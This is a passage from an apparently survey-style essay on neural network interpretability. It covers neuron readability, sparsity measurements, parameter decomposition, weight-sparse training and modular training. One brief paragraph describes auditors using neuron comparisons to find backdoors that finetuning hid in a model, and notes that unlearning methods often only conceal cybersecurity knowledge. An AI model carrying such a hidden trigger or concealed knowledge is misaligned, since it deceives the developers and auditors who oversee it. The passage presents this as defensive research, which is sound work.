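The figure also depends on how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Errors in the tools can push the figure in the other direction. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated responses came when "boat" was about to appear, which the tool missed because it only used earlier words. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. Cammarata considers the percentages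 rough and warns against relying on a single score.

Earlier figures were much lower. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Those studies used other models and other criteria, so the gap reflects changes in both the networks and the tools. *Towards Monosemanticity* also examined a very small transformer, which had little room for a separate neuron for each job.

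According to *Media Monitor*, Stanford researcher Chris Potts dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda said it was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. Both commented before Goodfire published its technical results on language models.

### How many neurons a token needs

Three weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied those results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and first tested how many of its neurons matter at a time. For every token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% left 320 of those experts' 4,096 neurons in each layer and raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

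To study individual neurons, Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose effect far outweighed the others. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

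Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that read only the description could tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted values simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover, counting only strong activations.
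- Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are stricter than asking whether a description sounds plausible, and they partly answer Potts. The first is the weakest because random text is an easy comparison. The description "US states" would distinguish passages about Colorado from most random passages, but not from passages about Utah. The second is more informative because the simulated values must be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use.

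The finding about sparsity drew a direct reply from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. This LessWrong account tested 23 open models, 17 of them dense, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed went up:

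| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For understanding a prediction, the number of neurons matters more than the share. A person can't read through 286,000 neurons for one token, even if each has a clear label. Part of the rise may come from how the limit works. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller amount, and they must reproduce their own predictions more exactly to stay within the limit.

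These figures are also hard to compare with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons. Their circuit accounts for a choice between two forms of a verb, whereas the loss depends on the probability of the correct token out of the whole vocabulary. A prediction can depend on a huge number of neurons even if a few hundred determine one aspect of it.

The replies to Tigges and colleagues also concern their choice of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token regardless of routing, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. The model is still sparser than the dense Gemma models, but the gap is smaller than it appeared from the original 7.8%.

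Routing can also make a neuron look more specialised than it is. If a router sends one expert only brackets, every neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on brackets, even if it would respond just as strongly to commas. To test for this in two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these clusters as within the experts, so much of the selectivity in those two models came from the sorting of the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose routing depends much less on which token it is processing, so the result may not apply there. The result is still a reason not to treat findings about expert neurons as findings about dense layers.

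An average over ordinary text can also hide a large rise in loss on a small part of that text. If a model's loss is normally about the same everywhere, it could double on 2.9% of the text and stay unchanged on the rest, and the average would rise by just 2.9%. The small average rise therefore doesn't guarantee that the weak activations never matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire texts, raises a related concern. One of the original reasons for taking models apart was to anticipate what they would do in untested situations, including ones unlike their training data. A description that works on a standard collection of text is weaker evidence about those situations.

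### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons focus on what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons output. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it might respond to unrelated inputs and still make one consistent contribution.

For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, since computer security and the New Testament are unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple and the same in both cases. An automated description of the text that activates it doesn't mention John.

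Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read a neuron's output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the result to translate a direction in a middle layer into the concepts it represents. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

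This is some of the clearest evidence that neurons make simple contributions, but it depends on the lens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average, and that an improved version of the lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The lens could also miss a second concept that it translates poorly, so the 1% figure applies only to concepts that the lens can read.

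Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the outputs of neurons in different layers are comparable. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to follow a computation through the network. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This makes virtual weights between distant neurons easier to interpret, because the sending and receiving neurons use approximately the same coordinates.

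The third objection they examined was that facts are spread over many neurons. They largely confirmed this earlier finding, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see how the model arrived at it.

### Readable neurons can still depend on one another

The findings about facts show that a neuron can be describable without being independent, though people often confuse the two properties. A neuron is describable if a short phrase predicts when it is active or what it adds. It is independent if removing or changing it affects only one job. The "John" neuron is easy to describe, but an engineer who removed it to make the model forget a password cracker would also weaken one of the ways the model recalls the author of a Gospel. Removing it might not even make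 the model forget either fact, because other neurons also contribute to both answers.

The payroll program would have the same problem if every variable had a clear name, such as `hours`, `tax_rate` or `age`, but every line of code used every variable. A programmer could understand each word in any line, but would still have to check the entire program to change the tax bands.

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that Cammarata's essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Labeling every neuron wouldn't necessarily meet his objection, because explaining the model also requires describing how the neurons work together. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the essay's claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations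 of neurons matter.

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. These form about 40 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and each pair has a virtual weight. Most of these weights may be unimportant, but researchers still have to find out which ones.

The size of a weight isn't a reliable guide to whether a connection matters. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even if every unit in a model were perfectly readable, the units' directions would still overlap in the crowded residual stream, and some pairs would have large weights between them that are useless or harmful to the model. They call these interference weights. For example, two units may have a large weight between them but never be active on the same text, so the connection looks like part of a circuit but does nothing.

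Small overlaps also add up. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. One unrelated neuron with the value 1 therefore changes the input of a later neuron by very little. But if 10,000 unrelated neurons all have the value 1, and their overlaps have random signs, the combined effect is typically about

√10,000 / 64 = 1.6

A single neuron with the value 1 that pointed in exactly the right direction would contribute 1. Training presumably arranges the directions better than chance would, since a model with this much noise would work badly. The calculation still shows why there could be a great deal of superposition in the stream between neurons, even if Cammarata is right that individual neurons rarely represent unrelated things.

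Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, small enough to examine, to study interference weights. They divided it into direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, and scored each connection by how much it changed the outputs and whether it helped. If researchers could identify interference weights accurately, they could delete them and might be left with a sparse network of connections that matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the virtual weights between features went unused over millions of tokens, which suggests there may be a lot to delete. These results concern learned features, but neurons write to the same crowded residual stream.

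The privileged basis has turned out to be more useful than premise 3 of the argument against natural parts suggested, because the individual neurons it marks out are often meaningful units. Premise 2, about connections across boundaries, is mostly unaffected. The neuron studies show that relatively few neurons are strongly active at a time, so less passes between neurons for any one token, but they don't identify groups of neurons that exchange little with the rest.

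Readable neurons can be useful without being independent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream, without further training or labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

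Comparing each neuron of a finetuned model (one that has had further training for a particular purpose) with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden in the model. An example is a backdoor, which makes a model act differently when its input contains a certain trigger. The auditor doesn't need to divide the model into modules, because they can look for differences from the original in individual neurons, which are readable.

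Removing knowledge from a model is hard. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and Shone and Dunlap examined public models on which developers had tried this with cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the models' neurons helped show how.

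## Pieces of the weights as the parts of a network

Neurons and learned features describe a network's activations, which the network computes using its weights. The Dallas experiment did not show whether the weights used to get from Dallas to Texas are separate from the weights used for everything else. Parameter decomposition addresses this question directly by dividing the weights into parts.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that transcoders can't settle what a network's parts are, because a transcoder is a different and usually wider network. Its features don't correspond to particular weights of the original, so they give an engineer little guidance on which weights to edit. If the parts are instead pieces of the weights, any combination of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights. The same method of splitting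 weights into pieces works on both attention and MLP blocks.

A network doesn't necessarily use all of its weights on every input. If a piece of a weight matrix responds only to one direction in the activations, it contributes nothing when the activations have no component along that direction.

### Many ways to cut one table

The simplest kind of piece is a rank-one table, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. It reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. Here are two ways to split the same table into rank-one pieces:

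```
by column:
3  1     3  0     0  1
1  3  =  1  0  +  0  3

by sum and difference:
3  1     2  2      1  −1
1  3  =  2  2  +  −1   1
```

There are infinitely many other splits, because any two read directions that don't lie on the same line give a valid one. The table alone gives no reason to prefer one split, but the inputs might. Suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). On (1, 1), the table outputs (4, 4). In the split by sum and difference, the first piece alone produces this output. In the split by column, the pieces produce (3, 1) and (1, 3), so both are necessary. If the inputs were multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1) instead, the split by column would need only one piece for each input.

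Both pieces in the split by sum and difference cover all four weights. The argument against natural parts is based on the lack of a boundary in the wiring, but these two pieces share the same wiring and differ in what they read and write. There can also be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

### Four criteria

Bushnaq and colleagues look for pieces that meet four conditions:

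- The pieces add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Any set of pieces that includes the needed ones gives the right output.
- Each piece is simple.

The third condition prevents a researcher from inventing a new piece for every input and declaring all the others unnecessary. Without it, this would be possible because, for any table W and input x, the single piece (Wx)xᵀ/(x·x) gives exactly the right output. The result would be a lookup table that explains nothing. In the example above, the invented piece for (1, 0) is the first column piece, and the invented piece for (1, 1) is the table of twos. If both are present when the input is (1, 0), the table of twos adds (2, 2) and turns the correct output (3, 1) into (5, 3).

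The condition also prevents two pieces from being counted as unnecessary just because their effects cancel. If one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output, so both count as needed. And it lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's answer on one prompt and another set explains its answer on a second prompt, the two sets together should explain both answers.

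To find out which pieces an input needs, the researchers train a second network, the causal-importance function. For each token, it gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The piece is then multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the strength is 0.7. Training adjusts the pieces and the importances together so that the output stays the same whatever r is.

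Giving every piece an importance of 1 would achieve this trivially, so training also includes a minimality loss, the average over tokens of

Σ |g|ᵖ

where p is a positive number. Splitting a needed piece in half doesn't reduce this loss, since the network needs both halves and each has an importance of 1. A squared penalty on the feature values of an autoencoder would be easier to cheat, because replacing one feature of value 1 with two copies of value 0.5 would halve it.

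### Three versions of the method

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with it. Every piece was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a prohibitive amount of memory. Researchers had to choose in advance how many pieces each input would use, and the method worked only in a narrow range of settings. It also estimated each piece's importance from gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing a piece.

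The stochastic method of June 2025 fixed all three. It uses rank-one pieces of single tables, which take far less memory. A piece of a 768 × 3,072 table needs 3,840 numbers, while the full table has about 2.4 million. The causal-importance function replaces both the gradients and the preset number of pieces, and training tests the importances with random values of r. The method recovered the known mechanisms of the toy models it was tried on, including two models that the earlier method had struggled with.

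But random values can miss bad combinations. Suppose 100 pieces judged unneeded each change an output by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. With random strengths, the total change is typically about 0.3, but keeping all the upward pieces and deleting all the downward ones changes the output by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues applied the stochastic method to language models, a deliberate search could find combinations that made the predictions worse than random.

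Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, includes such a search in training. An optimiser looks for the strengths that do the most damage, and the pieces and importances have to adapt. VPD also has a second penalty, because a rank-one piece can still do two jobs. If two mechanisms write in the same direction, their sum is also rank-one, and the minimality loss gives no reason to separate them. Some early pieces did have two unrelated jobs, one for positive and one for negative activations, much like Cammarata's neuron poles. The new penalty makes frequently used pieces disproportionately expensive. For a piece that is fully important on s tokens, it is proportional to

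s · log₂(1 + s)

One piece needed on eight tokens gets a penalty of 25.4, while two pieces needed on four tokens each get a total penalty of 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

They applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a varied collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP tables, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The method had 38,912 pieces available and used about 10,000. Each token needed 205 of them on average.

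For comparison, splitting every table without regard to the inputs would take up to 768 pieces per table, or 18,432 in all, and all of them might matter for any token. The lookup-table trick would need only 24 per token, one for each table. So 205 is small, but its value as evidence depends on how well the pieces meet the third condition.

The table below shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces present. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

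| Pieces present | Loss | Training matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

If the unneeded pieces made no difference, the last three rows would be the same. Without those pieces, the loss is only 0.23 above the original model's, but the original needed the last 88% of its training to improve by that much. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that when an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced just one layer of GPT-4, the model performed as if it had received only 10% of its training, but comparisons between such different models are rough.

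The adversarial test is harsher. The search could make changes only within the limits set by the importances, and it had to use the same strengths across a batch of text. The damage is a KL divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the originals, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Steps of search | Damage |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
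| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search has found a combination of supposedly unneeded changes that gives a much worse score than that.

Some failure is acceptable. In the example with 100 small contributions, the pieces hardly matter in normal use, and only a particular selection of them causes failure. Requiring the same strengths across a batch limits this kind of exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which pieces someone might realistically remove and whether the model would still behave as expected. That is sensible for an engineer with a specific edit in mind, but an auditor who wants to ignore most of a network needs a stronger guarantee.

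### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each block's output. VPD preserved the model's predictions better than these transcoders for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the model's final output, which is how VPD is trained. The best transcoders then did better than VPD in the conditions they were trained for. In one test, transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 and VPD raised it by 0.42.

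But the transcoders did much worse when conditions changed. For those trained on the original model's activations, loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. Those trained with such errors present had partly learned to compensate for them instead of copying the MLP blocks, and they failed when the errors were absent. VPD's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition.

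VPD also avoided feature splitting in this model. Given half, twice or four times as many pieces, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counting only those active at least once per million tokens), while transcoders used nearly all their available features, however many there were. VPD's stable count is evidence that the number of pieces reflects something about the network, but the pieces themselves varied between runs. With different random starts, the best-matching pieces had an average similarity of only 0.28, where 1 is identical.

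One test had a language model pick out which of several passages didn't activate a given part. VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only when weak importances were ignored. Heap and colleagues' results for random transformers are a reason not to rely on such scores.

### Attention computations that span heads

Attention heads look like natural parts because the architecture separates them, but a computation can be spread over several. VPD decomposes the tables that make queries and keys for all the heads in a layer together, so one piece can cover them all. The attention score between tokens t and s is then a sum over pairs of pieces:

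score = Σ (v_q · x_t)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Here x is the activation vector, v is the direction a piece reads, and u is the direction it writes for the head in question. The model also rotates the queries and keys according to the distance between the tokens. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which gives 720 pairs to study, and these pairs are the same for every prompt.

In that layer, one query piece and one key piece are active on nearly every token. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several of the six heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong, while removing other query pieces had little visible effect. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have found several partial copies of what appears to be a single mechanism.

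The query piece also works with a key piece that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to the boundaries of earlier phrases. Removing the query piece would disrupt both mechanisms. A more specialised query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there". It mostly operates in one head, and it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

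### Six pieces or 150

On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction when the rest were completely deleted. Six were enough, and raised the probability to 0.895. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and two detect the verb and signal that a pronoun may follow. But when the researchers let an adversarial search restore parts of the deleted pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005.

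When the explanation had to withstand such a search, it grew to 150 pieces, and the search could still lower the probability to 0.443. The six pieces produce the right answer but don't suppress other pathways that make different answers more likely. For "The prince lost", the robust explanation had 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the explanation for the princess prompt. Running the princess prompt with only the six main pieces from the prince prompt produced "his", which suggests that male pronouns are the model's default.

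Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same problem, because researchers usually test them by removing everything else in one fixed way. They doubt that masks like those of Csordás and colleagues would survive partial ablation. If they are right, some of the best evidence for small, separate parts in trained networks shows what is sufficient for a behaviour but leaves out much of what normally contributes to it.

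### Editing one piece

If a piece is a real part, changing it should change one thing. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece in the third layer that is active on the first characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces:

new table = old table + (new write direction − old write direction) × (read direction)ᵀ

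The edit worked, but not as cleanly as LoRA, a standard way of finetuning a model by adding a small trained correction to its weights. When trained on 947 examples, LoRA achieved the same success with fewer side effects, both near emoticons and in other text. With only 10 examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The manual edit is easier to understand and needs no labelled examples, which could matter when they are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so other edits would probably be harder.

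### Does a single weight have one role?

A table with only one nonzero number is also rank-one, so every network already comes divided into simple pieces, its individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether those pieces have describable roles across all of a model's training text:

1. Set one MLP weight to zero and find the tokens whose predictions change most.
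2. Have a language model write short programs that describe where those tokens occur, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where a program's condition holds, and measure how much of the damage this repairs (the recovery).
4. Restore it only where the condition doesn't hold, and measure the same thing (the inverse).
5. Keep the program with the highest score and test it on new text.

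The score is the lower of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0004. If restoring it only where the condition holds lowers the loss to 2.00005, the recovery is 0.875. If restoring it only where the condition doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.00036, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then the lower of 0.875 and 0.9, which is 0.875. A weight passed if its score was at least 0.75 and the condition held on no more than half of the tokens.

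They tested two dense models and two sparse ones, which were trained so that about 98–99% of their weights were zero. The percentages below cover only nonzero weights. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Text used to write the program | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
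| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Almost no weight in the dense models has a role that this method can describe. In the sparse code model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which handle numbers of different lengths.

The dense results partly reflect the limits of the test. Removing a single weight from a dense model rarely changes the loss by as much as 0.0001, so its effect is hard to tell from noise. The programs can only describe nearby tokens, so a weight that matters in passages about a particular person would fail. Stronger language models also wrote better programs, and the choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order. Even when a weight passes, its program describes only when the weight matters, not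 what it does. Still, the results are a good reason to look for pieces of a dense network that combine many weights.

### What the decomposition assumes

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that one must first assume that networks larger than toy models have mechanisms at all. Since training explicitly rewards decompositions that need few pieces, finding one is only weak evidence that the assumption is true.

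The result would have counted against the assumption, at least for rank-one pieces, if most pieces had needed an importance near 1 on most tokens to preserve the output. A useful control would be to decompose a network with random weights. If its pieces were equally sparse and robust, the sparsity of the trained network's pieces wouldn't show that training had created parts. The method is least likely to pass the adversarial test by accident, but VPD passes only a weak version of it. Failure would also be inconclusive, because it could mean that the network has no such parts, that the importances are inaccurate, or that a better search would find better pieces.

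Even perfect pieces could interact. Two pieces of an MLP block's first table might send 2 and −3 to the same ReLU neuron, which then outputs 0 but would output 2 without the piece that sends −3. The pieces add up in the table, but the nonlinearity makes the effect of one depend on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how often pieces strongly affect the same neurons on the same tokens, and found preliminary signs that the interactions are simpler than they could be. Their diagrams of connections between pieces show how much each influences the next on a particular prompt, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

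Larger models would also take a lot of compute to decompose. Going by its published dimensions, the causal-importance function has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it was used on. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger function, and deeper models may need more steps of adversarial search in training. The number of pieces per token might also grow, as the number of neurons did in inneratom-ai's tests of dense models. One way Bushnaq and colleagues propose to reduce the compute is to decompose a model using only text relevant to a particular question. This could help an auditor with a specific concern, but it would miss parts that matter only on other text.

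## What happens when the architecture or the training is changed

When a method such as VPD finds only rough parts in a network, either the network has no better ones or the method can't find them. One way to tell is to apply the same method to a network with fewer connections or a different training procedure. If it finds small, separate parts there, the method isn't the only obstacle. Cammarata ran an experiment of this kind by retraining InceptionV1 with some architectural improvements, after which its last layer became readable.

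### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every update, they kept a chosen number of the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, so training determined which connections remained. They started with a dense network and lowered that number over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

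They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a fixed level of performance while they held every other node at its average value. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. At any level of performance, circuits in the sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

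The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the circuit's nine edges. A single MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has over 12,000 connections.

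A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which suggests they may use a similar mechanism.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and don't expect them ever to match the best models. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding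 AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts remain spread over several nodes that also do other things.

Leo Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the approach is appealing because, when most weights are zero, researchers can be sure that the interactions are sparse and that there are no interference weights to sort out.

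Sparse weights account for only part of the 16-fold difference. The models also had a limit on activations that set three quarters of them to zero at each type of node, which made the circuits somewhat cleaner. Counting edges also favours sparse models. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a network that keeps 5% of its weights has about five. The sparse circuit looks 20 times smaller, even though it has just as many nodes to understand.

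### Small circuits that the model may not use

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So how edges were counted doesn't fully explain the original result.

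But Drori also found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", where the model would normally predict "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real pronoun task had about 10 nodes.

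Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. When both people had the same gender, one full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits extracted from that model gave it a probability close to zero, so they had followed the wrong rule.

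Drori attributes the problem to the search, not to weight-sparse training. The 16-fold figure is therefore a comparison between the smallest circuits that can do a task. Such circuits, like the six pieces that were enough for "The princess lost", may leave out much of what either model does.

Sparse models also did better in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights, which avoids this search. Their two models trained on simple stories are a good controlled comparison because they had the same architecture and only one had a sparsity constraint.

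### Removing connections after training

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether deleting connections from a trained network is enough to create separate parts. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights in DeiT-III, a vision transformer, and then trained it further to recover accuracy. Modularity, measured as the n-cut of shuffled weights minus the n-cut of the real ones, rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%.

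Pruning didn't make the computation simpler. For each of 100 categories, Zhang found a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that category. In the dense model, these circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. In the pruned models, they were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points and overlapped at least as much. The pruned models' circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

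Two controls make this result more convincing. Zhang gave a dense model the same extra training without pruning it, and its circuits grew by 0.24 points. Pruning added another 0.58 points. Zhang also stopped normalization layers from amplifying the remaining nodes after the others were replaced with averages. That amplification would have made the pruned models' circuits look smaller. Drori found that a similar precaution made circuits in the story models much larger.

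The contrast with Gao and colleagues' models suggests that the timing of the removal matters. A network that loses connections early in training can learn to compute with the remaining ones, while DeiT-III had already learned its computations before any were removed. But Gao and colleagues also removed far more weights and used language models, so timing isn't the only possible explanation.

### Training a network to form clusters

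Golechha and colleagues kept the ordinary architecture and added a reward for clustered weights. They defined clusterability as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

In an image classifier with ordinary training, the best division into two clusters had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. If the clusters are equal in size, typical weights within a cluster are only about 22% larger than weights between clusters.

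Their training objective subtracts a multiple of C from the usual loss. Before training, they divided each layer into four equal blocks of adjacent neurons. They could have grouped the neurons differently with equal success, because the neurons in an untrained layer are interchangeable. This is the same symmetry that makes modules hard to find after training (premise 3).

The reward created clusters and didn't always hurt performance. A small transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly, with no connections left between clusters. In the image classifier, circuits for individual categories had 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary version than in the clustered one. The connections between clusters made up only 0.4% of the parameters, so deleting them can't account for the difference.

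However, the clusters did not specialise more than arbitrary blocks of neurons in the ordinary networks. One cluster in the image classifier was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks in the ordinary version also specialised in certain categories. In a Gemma language model finetuned on chemistry questions, neither version had clusters for particular kinds of question, and the clustered version performed worse. This is possibly because the reward applied to each matrix separately, so the next layer in a transformer can mix the clusters' outputs again.

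### Assigning functions to regions

A more direct approach is to control which data each region of the network learns from. During training, every example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, masks the gradients so that chosen data updates only a chosen region. For instance, computer code might update only one block of neurons. Deleting that block should then remove the network's ability to code and leave its other abilities intact.

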